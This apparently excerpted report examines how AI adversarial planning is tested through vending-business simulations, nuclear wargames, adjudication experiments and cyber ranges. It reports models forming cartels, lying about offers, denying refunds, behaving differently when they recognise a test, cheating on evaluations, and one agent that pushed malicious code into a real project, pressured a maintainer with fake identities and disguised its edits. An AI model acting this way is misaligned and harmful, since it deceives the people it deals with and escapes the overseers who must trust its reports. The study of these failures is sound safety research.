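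Researchers have since turned to general models, and in 2025 Duffy and colleagues published software that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy. In a comment on the Werewolf test, a member of a team that had run Diplomacy games between models reported that the models differed dramatically in how often they betrayed allies, and that the surrounding software changed each model's behavior in a different way. These differences in style don't show how close general models have come to Cicero or to good human players.

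### Running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests models in longer contests. According to TechFeed, each model in Vending-Bench 2 starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model is scored only on its final bank balance. It has to negotiate with suppliers, some of them fraudulent. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another.

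Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Some of the failures had nothing to do with an opponent. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy notes about 100 times per run. At its highest reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled its memory, so it had to summarize and forget earlier events more often. Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower setting, but still worse than Opus 4.7.

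A final balance therefore depends on both adversarial planning and ordinary management. Money lost to fraud and prices agreed with suppliers are better measures of how a model handles an opponent, although a model that forgets an earlier warning will also do badly on them.

Andon Labs had caught earlier Claude models lying about refunds and using their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, but found neither behavior in Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often, and frequently threatened a price war against those who broke the agreement. It often recognized that it was in a simulation, and when it declined to do something unethical, its reasoning seemed to be about possible punishment. Its behavior, good or bad, may therefore not predict what it would do in a real business.

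The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published 12 days later, describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models. Claude Opus 5 followed in July and set a record average balance of $11,182, but it also invented rival bids to use on its suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

*Your AI Will Cheat on Its Own Test* (Stratta, 2026) summarizes Andon Labs' findings from six Arena runs in which Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5 formed price cartels in all six. It also offered to buy spare water at 60 cents a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol sent 150 bottles before being paid. Opus 5 couldn't resell them in time, so it falsely claimed that the offer had expired. It reversed its decision the next morning and paid the $90.

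| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance | about $7,400 | about $7,000 |
| Price truces broken | 2 | 11 |
| Refund requests approved | 71% | 10% |
| Refunds paid over six runs | $655 | $8.54 |

The balances are from TechFeed and the other figures from Stratta. Andon Labs treats the two models as tied for first place and estimates that Opus 5 gained at most a few hundred dollars by refusing refunds. A ranking by profit would have shown the two models as equally good competitors and would not have shown the large difference in how they treated customers and rivals.

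### Skill that falls and returns

To explain Opus 4.8's results, Stratta quotes Anthropic's report on the model. According to the report, the company had removed training on business skills and "robustness against adversarial agents" because that training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior." Stratta concludes that the misconduct may have the same cause as the competence people want.

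In Andon Labs' own account, Opus 4.8 formed cartels and made threats, although Stratta writes that it did neither. Stratta also writes that the model was scammed 30 times more often, but that figure refers to the amount of money lost, which a few very large payments could have driven up. The model's heavy use of reasoning explains part of its poor result, and that part doesn't indicate weaker adversarial skill.

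Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all capability tests, including software engineering and reasoning, but was somewhat less robust in several settings where models act as agents, for example against prompt injection. General ability rose from one release to the next while at least some skills against an opponent fell, so anyone who estimated the planning gap from coding scores would have got the direction of the change wrong.

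It is less clear why the skill came back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 across the board, with its largest gains in agent safety in resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic may have restored some of the training, or general progress may have made up for its absence. GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that a model can compete this well with much less misconduct, even if skill and misconduct went together in Anthropic's training.

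A score for adversarial planning therefore applies to one release and can't safely be carried over to the next. A low score is also weak evidence of what the same model could do after more training. If leaving out one part of the training can make a model easy to cheat, restoring it might quickly make the model hard to cheat again, much as training nearly tripled one team's win rate in Mafia.

Regular testing would catch such changes, but only if the tests stay the same. Anthropic's document for Opus 4.8 has sections on Vending-Bench 2 and on testing by Andon Labs. Its document for Opus 5 lists neither, and describes the model as Anthropic's most aligned to date on an automated audit. Four days later, Andon Labs published its findings about cartels and broken truces.

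Removing adversarial training could make a model less dangerous as an opponent and so easier to trust. But developers use models as monitors too, and a monitor that believes a fraudulent supplier may also believe a hostile model's excuse. A developer might therefore want to keep this training in monitors and leave it out of the models they watch, and would need to score models separately in each role to know whether that had worked.

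## Wargames

Andon Labs could rank its vending businesses by their bank balances, but many conflicts have no comparable score, because nobody can stage them for real and no rulebook covers everything the two sides might try. A wargame simulates such a conflict on paper or on a computer, with people or models making the decisions for each side.

To run the contested database migration as a wargame, the organizers would first write a scenario describing the company, its network and the access the intruder already has. One team would play the engineers and another the intruder, each with only the information its side would have. Both teams would submit their moves every turn, and an adjudicator, either a person or a model, would then decide what happens. Suppose the engineers close all the stolen accounts they know about, and the intruder's team says it set up a spare account a month ago. The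 adjudicator would have to decide whether the engineers would have found it. After the game, everyone would go through the record and discuss why each side acted as it did.

### Fixed rules and free judgment

Wargames differ in how much freedom adjudicators have to decide results. In the 1820s, umpires of the early wargame Kriegsspiel settled each clash with tables and dice, as Epstein recounts in *Thumb on the scale* (2026). By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgment instead, because the rules were too slow for real operations. The US Naval War College's handbook still names both methods. Rigid adjudication uses rules and data that the designers fixed in advance, while free adjudication relies on the adjudicator's professional judgment. In the semi-rigid method, the lead adjudicator can change the result that the rules give.

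Fixed rules treat all players alike, but they cover only the moves that the designers expected. An adjudicator who isn't bound by fixed rules can rule on any move, including one that uses the spare account. This makes open-ended wargames attractive for studying oversight.

Most wargames were built to teach people or explore a problem, and a game can do either well without showing which side planned better. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) describes good professional games as expensive, one-time research projects in which the decisions along the way may matter more than the ending. *Playing the Adversary* (NSI Cyber and Tech Center, 2026), a report on a NATO Arctic crisis game, examines whether an AI adversary can behave realistically and coherently. A realistic opponent may not be a strong one, since real governments make mistakes.

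There are exceptions. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists the use of wargames to evaluate US officers among its October stories. Some designers build "analytic" wargames, which work like experiments, with controlled variables and many repeats. But most of the self-described analytic games reviewed in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) had too few control runs and lacked a proper test of whether their findings could be due to chance.

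### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, which makes 21 games. Every turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own abilities.
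2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal, announcing what it intended to do, and a private action, which could be different.

Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option had a number, but the models were given only verbal descriptions. Nuclear signaling, such as putting forces on alert, started at 125. Using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons started at 450, threatening a strategic attack at 850, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of coming out more extreme than the model had chosen. Only the model that made the move was told when this was an accident.

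A program then calculated the result, so no adjudicator had to judge the plans. The side with the higher action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game immediately. Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine were open-ended. The table excludes games between copies from the wins but includes them in the last two columns.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it made strategic threats or went further |
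|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear actions.

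### Forecasts and false signals

The forecasts are the most direct evidence of planning skill. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions missed the opponent's action by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Even on a scale that reaches 1,000, it is hard to judge whether these errors are small without a baseline, such as always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action.

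The worst forecasts came near deadlines. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. A player about to lose has little reason to hold back, so a strong planner should have expected a risky last move. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted a milder move.

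The models could use their signals to deceive. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 on the scale, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as building trust at low stakes to exploit it later, and notes that opponents failed to adapt although they could see Claude's record.

It is less clear how much these signals deceived anyone. One passage of the paper implies that opponents saw a signal before learning what the sender had done, but according to the detailed description of a turn, they saw it only on the next turn. If the second account is right, opponents saw a false signal together with the action that exposed it, so the signal could affect only the sender's reputation.

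Payne's most striking example of deception also has a simpler explanation: Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's past behavior and was surprised when it changed. After 18 turns of mostly restrained play, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign against Gemini that an accident turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2's signal that turn was honest, since it signaled 725 and chose 725.

### Skill and aggressiveness

The win rates are much weaker evidence about planning, because the scoring rule rewards aggression directly. A model that chose a higher action than its opponent every turn would gain territory every turn. Models had some reason for caution, since nuclear combat destroyed both sides' forces and the game ended if both chose all-out war, but wins still followed escalation closely. GPT-5.2's median peak action was 175 in open-ended games, where it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, the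 median rose to 900 and it won six of eight games.

GPT-5.2's early losses seem to come from restraint rather than poor planning. Its forecasts were nearly as accurate as Claude's. Opponents took advantage of its restraint, and its reasoning often mentioned this. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made the model reluctant to escalate, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. A model that avoids using nuclear weapons even when that means losing gets a low score in this game, however well it plans.

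One way to separate planning skill from willingness to escalate would be to enter a simple program that always picks a highly escalatory action, much as Müller and Müller tested models against a simple bidding program. If the escalating program won as often as Claude, the win rate would mostly measure willingness to escalate.

There were also few games. Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, but a player with an even chance in each game would win at least eight about 19% of the time. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines is harder to attribute to chance. If its six wins and six losses had been spread randomly across its games, all four open-ended games would have been losses only about 3% of the time. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

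The change matters for oversight even if it shows nothing about skill, because a developer who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was passive. Payne recommends testing models under different time limits as well as in different scenarios.

League and Dawson question whether the escalation came from the models. They ran a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The crisis stayed short of war, both in the original version and in a second one where Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

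League and Dawson suggest that the objective drives escalation more than the model's disposition does. Payne's scenarios also pushed some players toward attack, for example by telling them that an opportunity might not come again. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) instead blames training text that covers coercion and deterrence far more than de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and concede that they can't tell the explanations apart. Their game differed from Payne's in its objective and in using free-form moves instead of a menu, and either difference could matter.

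The wording of the question can change what a test measures. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

### Comparisons with people

Older studies also found that models were aggressive, though the models they tested are now long out of date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested, including GPT-4, escalated at first. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, their behavior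 depended heavily on how the scenario was framed, and they could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

A newer comparison found some resemblance between models and people, though it soon faded. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, four simulations that MBA students had played at US universities. Three were about tensions in the Middle East, around Taiwan and in the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire. Each group of students played one country or organization and, in each round, chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options.

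In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second, they did so 16% to 33% of the time. Random choices from lists of that length would match the students' 17% to 33% of the time, so in the second round the models agreed with the students about as often as chance. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round.

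Solopova and colleagues point out that agreement with people doesn't show that a choice was good. The study had one student group in each role, so it also can't show how often two groups of people would have agreed. The models never played against the students, so the study doesn't measure a planning gap.

The US military's "Mindgame" tournament should come closer to testing how well an AI plans against an opponent. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that members of the armed forces, government civilians and defense contractors could apply to play online against an AI made by Strategy Robot. The games involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups and run on Command Professional Edition, a commercial wargame program. According to the Marine Corps announcement, the AI uses game-theory techniques to adapt its plans to the opponent,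 unlike a scripted computer player.

The tournament was due to run from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027, and no results have appeared yet. They will be easier to interpret if the organizers report how experienced the players were and whether both sides had equal forces, information and time to issue orders. Because the system was built for strategy, like the Stratego program Ataraxos, the results may be weak evidence about general models.

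### When the adjudicator decides who wins

In an open-ended game, a team can succeed by making a good plan or by describing an average one convincingly. Epstein cites the wargaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that adjudicators are the dominant players in a game rather than impartial controllers, because they decide what situation everyone else faces.

A model acting as adjudicator can be biased. Studies that Epstein reviews found that AI judges may favor longer answers and text like their own. A player based on the same model as the adjudicator could therefore have an advantage unrelated to planning. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, a model also wrote the consequences of each decision, so some of the escalation may have come from the adjudicator. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists five ways such games can fail, including escalation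 through adjudication and the fact that nobody can see how the adjudicator reached its rulings.

Persuading an adjudicator is still a relevant skill, because a model that opposed its overseers might have to talk its way out of suspicion. But if a score mixes persuasion with planning, overseers can't use it to determine whether they need to search more carefully for hidden plans or trust the model's explanations less.

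Epstein tested how much the outcome of a wargame depends on the method of adjudication. The test used 378 actions from nine games about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. For each action, the player stated its chance of success and listed arguments for and against. The adjudicator used these to set a target number, and the action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus or minus a modifier, reached it. Epstein then had AI judges rule on the same actions with the same dice rolls, so any change in the outcome came from the judge.

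| Change | Outcomes that changed when the judge could adjust the rulebook's target | Outcomes that changed when the judge set the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 rules again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rules again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Each game had 42 actions, so a judge free to set its own targets would change about six outcomes per game if it ruled a second time. Replacing the judge with a model from another developer changed only slightly more. The effect on a live game would probably be larger, because the players in Epstein's test followed a script. Real players would respond to each changed outcome, which could change the rest of the game.

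A panel of four AI judges disagreed with the rulebook on the outcomes of 40 of the 378 actions, but the total number of successes differed by only eight. An organizer who checked only the success rate would have missed most of the differences. Removing one judge changed 3.8% of outcomes, so no single judge had much control. The spread of the judges' ratings is supposed to show where a ruling is uncertain, but it did not indicate which rulings were fragile.

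Because the players followed a script, the experiment measured how consistent the judges were and not how easily a player could persuade them. The rulebook itself shows how persuasion could work. If a player says an action has an *s*% chance of success, the target is

(100 − *s*)/5 + 1,

rounded to a whole number. Suppose the player's arguments add 2 to the roll. A player who states 60% has a target of 9 and needs to roll at least 7, which happens 70% of the time. If the same player states 90%, the target is 3, and any roll except a 1 succeeds. The chance of success rises to 95% although the plan is no better.

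The stated odds influenced the judges that set their own targets much less, but those judges were also the least consistent. Fixed rules therefore prevent this kind of persuasion only if they don't rely on any of the player's claims. Epstein notes that the Naval War College's version of rigid adjudication meets this condition, because its tables use data that don't depend on them.

### What a score would need

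A wargame that measures planning skill needs a clear objective that every player knows, and a score that matches it. Simple programs that always attack or always wait should score badly. If one of them scores well, the designers need to change the scoring before comparing models.

Fixed rules should decide moves where possible. Several adjudicators, either people or different models, should rule on the rest without knowing who is playing or seeing one another's decisions. The organizers could also have all plans rewritten in the same short format, so that style and length matter less. Epstein recommends publishing the method, how often each adjudicator rules differently on the same move, and how many rulings each conclusion depends on. One published finding from the games in the test depended on only 15 rulings.

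The organizers also need to repeat whole games, with the players swapping sides. They need about 190 games for an 80% chance of telling a player who wins 60% of the time from an equal opponent. If inconsistent adjudication reversed the result of 15% of games at random, the stronger player would appear to win only 57%, and the organizers would need about 400 games. AI players make it practical to run this many, but repetition only averages out random errors. If an adjudicator always prefers one player's style, running more games won't reduce that bias.

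Estimating a planning gap would require people to play under the same conditions as the models, preferably against both the models and one another. They should resemble the overseers in question, since beating MBA students doesn't show that a model could outplan a security team.

Finally, the score should reflect differences in skill that the organizers already know about. To test this, they could have a model play normally, then with much less time to think or without its notes from earlier turns. If the score hardly changes, it is probably measuring something other than skill. The simulated escape from an AI company gave reason to worry about this, because rules meant to reward better plans had little effect on the results.

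None of the wargames described here meets all of these conditions. Meeting them would make open-ended games much less useful, because the more moves the rules settle in advance, the less chance a player has to find one the designers overlooked. Matlin's answer is to use open-ended wargames as stress tests, which can expose a failure but cannot show that a system is safe. If the intruder's team thinks of a way in that the engineers had missed, the engineers should look into it even if the adjudicator ruled that it would have failed.

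## Cybersecurity exercises

In the wargame version of the database migration, an adjudicator had to decide whether the engineers would have found the intruder's spare account. If the organizers built a working copy of the company's network instead, the intruder's team could try to log in. A cybersecurity exercise can therefore allow moves that its designers didn't anticipate and still produce a clear result. But it measures planning against an opponent only if someone is defending the network, and most tests of AI models have no defender.

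### Puzzles, ranges and live exercises

The simplest format is a puzzle contest, usually called capture the flag. The player gets a program or computer with a weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The puzzle does not change while the player works on it.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker has to link many such steps, moving from one computer to the next. An undefended range is a much longer task, but it is still "a puzzle with a fixed solution", according to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026).

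In a live exercise, a second side defends the network and can close accounts or change passwords during the attack. This is the only one of the three formats that tests adversarial planning.

Many of the puzzles are now too easy for the best models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its puzzles by how much experience a person would need to solve them, and no model could solve an expert-level one before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the institute now limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task when it estimates their time horizons, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate one.

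### A 32-step attack with nobody defending

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

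Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second, later that month, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The newest results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two institutes published in July and updated in August.

| Model | Results published | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
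|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July–August 2026 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | July–August 2026 | 6 and 7 |

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22, and the leading US models of the summer completed 28.5. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as the models that nearly complete the range.

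Ten attempts are enough to show that the leading models outperform Opus 4.6, but not to rank them against one another. Even the rise from three completions to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be chance. But other evidence suggests that the newer version was stronger. It was the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and it did so in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office network.

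These figures probably still understate what the models can do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power during an attempt added a similar amount of progress, with no sign of leveling off.

No one defended the network in any of these tests. According to the joint assessment, The Last Ones also has no defensive software and no penalty for setting off security alerts, and its designers deliberately left a path through the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it has access to them.

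A model that completes the range has carried out a long plan, as in the uncontested migration, but it has not shown that it can change its plan when someone interferes. AISI adds that when a model stalls, it is unclear from the result whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long plan. In May 2026 AISI said it was adding active defenses to its ranges, but as of late October its blog (2026) listed no results from a defended range.

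*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 short challenges of three kinds. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting weaknesses, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion, the kind closest to facing an opponent. There were too few challenges to establish a trend, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model's skill at avoiding defenders improves as quickly as its skill at attacking.

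OpenAI classes GPT-6 Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. In Irregular's tests, no attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. Both statements concern how strong a fixed target is. Stronger protection makes a computer harder to attack, but the model faces an opponent only when someone changes that protection in response to the attack.

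### What happened when models defended

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same attacking model against networks with and without a defending model. They report that the attacker succeeded in 41–100% of undefended tests but only 0–55% of defended ones. The researchers work at the University of Naples Federico II, the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, and CYBER RANGES, which sells cyber ranges. Both companies could gain from the conclusion that ranges need AI defenders.

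The percentages combine two kinds of count. On two of the three platforms, the researchers counted the flags the attacker captured. On the third, provided by CYBER RANGES, they counted the computers the attacker fully controlled.

The two headline ranges also cover different networks. The 41% comes from eight undefended networks, where the attacker had an hour for each and captured 67 of 164 flags. The researchers added defenders to only two of those eight, and the attacker had scored above 41% on both without them. The table shows all four networks that they tested both with and without defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker throughout.

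| Network | No defender | Least effective defense | Most effective defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| Large test network | 20 of 30 flags | 21 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags |
| Simulated company | 11 of 13 computers | 11 of 13 computers | 6 of 13 computers |
| Two linked organizations | 16 computers | 0 computers | 0 computers |

The 55% seems to come from dividing the simulated company's six computers by the 11 that the attacker had taken without a defender. Dividing by all 13 would give 46%. The headline also leaves out the less effective defenses, which let the attacker take 60% to 85% of the flags or computers on three of the networks.

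On the test networks, a defender on just one computer made little difference. In the small network, the defender secured the main web server within five minutes, but the attacker used a second web server with the same weakness. This resembles the earlier example, where audits caught nine kinds of violation and missed the tenth. Putting a defender on every computer, or giving one defender control of all of them, stopped the attacker completely.

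However, those complete defenses involved very little planning against an opponent. In the small network, the central defender locked down every computer within three minutes, whereas an attacker facing no defender had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag. The attacker therefore mostly faced a harder puzzle rather than an opponent who responded to its moves. In the large network, the defenders succeeded by making every server unreachable. A company that did this would also stop its own business, which the flag count doesn't measure. An overseer can likewise stop a hostile model by refusing everything it proposes, but this also loses the model's useful work.

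### How far to trust the difference

The researchers ran most combinations of attacker, defender and network only once, and results varied a lot even without a defender. In an earlier undefended session on the simulated company, the attacker took only six computers because some workstations crashed, the same number it later took against the most effective defender. The attack's length is somewhat better evidence that the defense worked, since it rose from 4 hours and 11 minutes to 12 hours and 9 minutes.

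The comparison for the two linked organizations is also unclear because the undefended attack ran much longer. The attacker took 16 computers without opposition, but needed about 48 hours over several sessions. The defended sessions ended after less than seven hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, in which the attacker took three computers in about four hours.

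In one of those defended sessions, the defender was alias2-mini, a much smaller model, which put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls and never detected the attack. The attacker still took over no computers in 4 hours and 39 minutes, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place. But with the same protections and no defender, the attacker had taken over three computers in about the same time. A difference of three computers between defended and undefended sessions can therefore arise with almost no effective defense.

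The tests favored the defender in some ways. It had administrators' passwords and a full description of the network, and on the CYBER RANGES networks it got a 30-minute head start. Real defenders often have similar advantages. The attacker made thousands of conspicuous login attempts despite instructions to be stealthy, so the researchers think their results overstate how easily a defender would detect an attack.

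The sessions on the CYBER RANGES networks came closest to a contest of plans. When Opus 4.6 defended the two organizations, it noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and 16 minutes later shut out the attacker, which then spent six hours trying other ways in, without success. At the simulated company, the defender changed the passwords but failed to secure its own monitoring system. The attacker got into that system and, like the intruder who reads the engineers' messages during the migration, learned what the defender had done. It used the records of the password changes to recover its access.

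Early detection wasn't enough for the small model, alias2-mini, to protect the simulated company. It noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but it changed no passwords and locked itself out of its own computer four hours in. The attacker took 11 computers, as many as it had without a defender. On the test networks, where the defender mainly had to apply standard protections quickly, alias2-mini defended about as well as Opus 4.6, even though it had captured no flags there as an attacker. A weak planner may be good enough when the right defense is known in advance, but not when it has to predict the opponent's next move.

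How much an undefended test overstates an attacker's success depends on the defense. In the large network, the same attacker captured 20 flags with no defender, 18 to 21 with a defender on one computer, and none with defenders on every computer. Developers therefore can't correct an undefended score by a standard amount and have to run the test against the defense they plan to use.

### Why a little detection can matter

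Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and each step has the same independent chance *d* of giving the attacker away. The chance of finishing unnoticed is

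(1 − *d*)^32.

| Chance of detection at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

If a model completes an attack on an undefended target 70% of the time, a 5% chance of detection per step would cut its success rate to about 14%, assuming detection always ends the attack.

Both assumptions can fail against a capable opponent. An attacker that knows what the defenders watch can choose quieter steps, which lowers *d*. Both defenders of the simulated company detected the attacker but did not stop it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect AI agents to vary their behavior more than conventional attack software does, which would make them harder to recognize.

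### People against models

In April 2026, ten student teams and a team made up entirely of AI agents defended computer networks at the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. According to *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Star, each student team had won a regional contest, while Anthropic entered the AI team, which worked with little help from employees. For two days, seven experienced security professionals attacked the teams' computers, and a team lost points whenever the attackers got in and stole data.

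Anthropic's AI team finished seventh of eleven, ahead of four regional champions, and Dakota State University won. Each student team had eight members, while Anthropic's had up to 32 agents. The Star concludes that AI systems can't yet match the most promising students, but the ranking supports this only for the top six teams.

It is hard to estimate a planning gap from this result, partly because the teams did not all face the same attackers. Two of the professionals focused on the AI team while the others attacked the students. Those two relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the AI team faced experts with AI help. The competition also produced only one ranking, and it took place before most of the progress on The Last Ones.

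It does show what people still contributed. The attackers' agents worked quickly and on many computers at once, and one broke into a defending team's machine while its operator was at lunch. Another installed malicious software on its own operator's computer to see what the software would do. The professionals kept their agents on narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes, so they did much of the planning while the agents carried it out.

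Not every test on a defended network includes an opponent. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes an exercise in which models tried to take over a defended network without any supporting software. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, scored them from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than from the models' own accounts. Only Claude Mythos gained full control. Scoring from logs guards well against exaggerated claims, but sensors hinder an attack only if someone acts on what they record.

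Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier study by Balassone and others in which model-driven attackers and defenders competed directly, working at the same time. The study found no significant difference between how well models attacked and how well they defended. The commercial platform for those contests has since closed, so nobody can repeat them with newer models.

### When tests reached real systems

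Models sometimes score well by going outside the exercise. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one attacking team captured 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers could verify only 14 because the agents had looked up published solutions. When defenders blocked the attacker, it sometimes turned to the platform hosting the range. In one session it read the defender's instructions, including passwords, from a computer both were using. The researchers then moved the two sides to separate machines.

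In several tests in 2026, models acted against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

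In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure one of its maintainers. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting over under a new name. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The agent was planning against an opponent, although nobody had set out to test this. It had to predict what a suspicious reviewer would believe, and it changed its approach when the first attempt failed. Its planning was not good enough to succeed, but AISI warns that several cases were close and that the outcome depended on people being alert.

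Anthropic (2026) assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems. One outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth:

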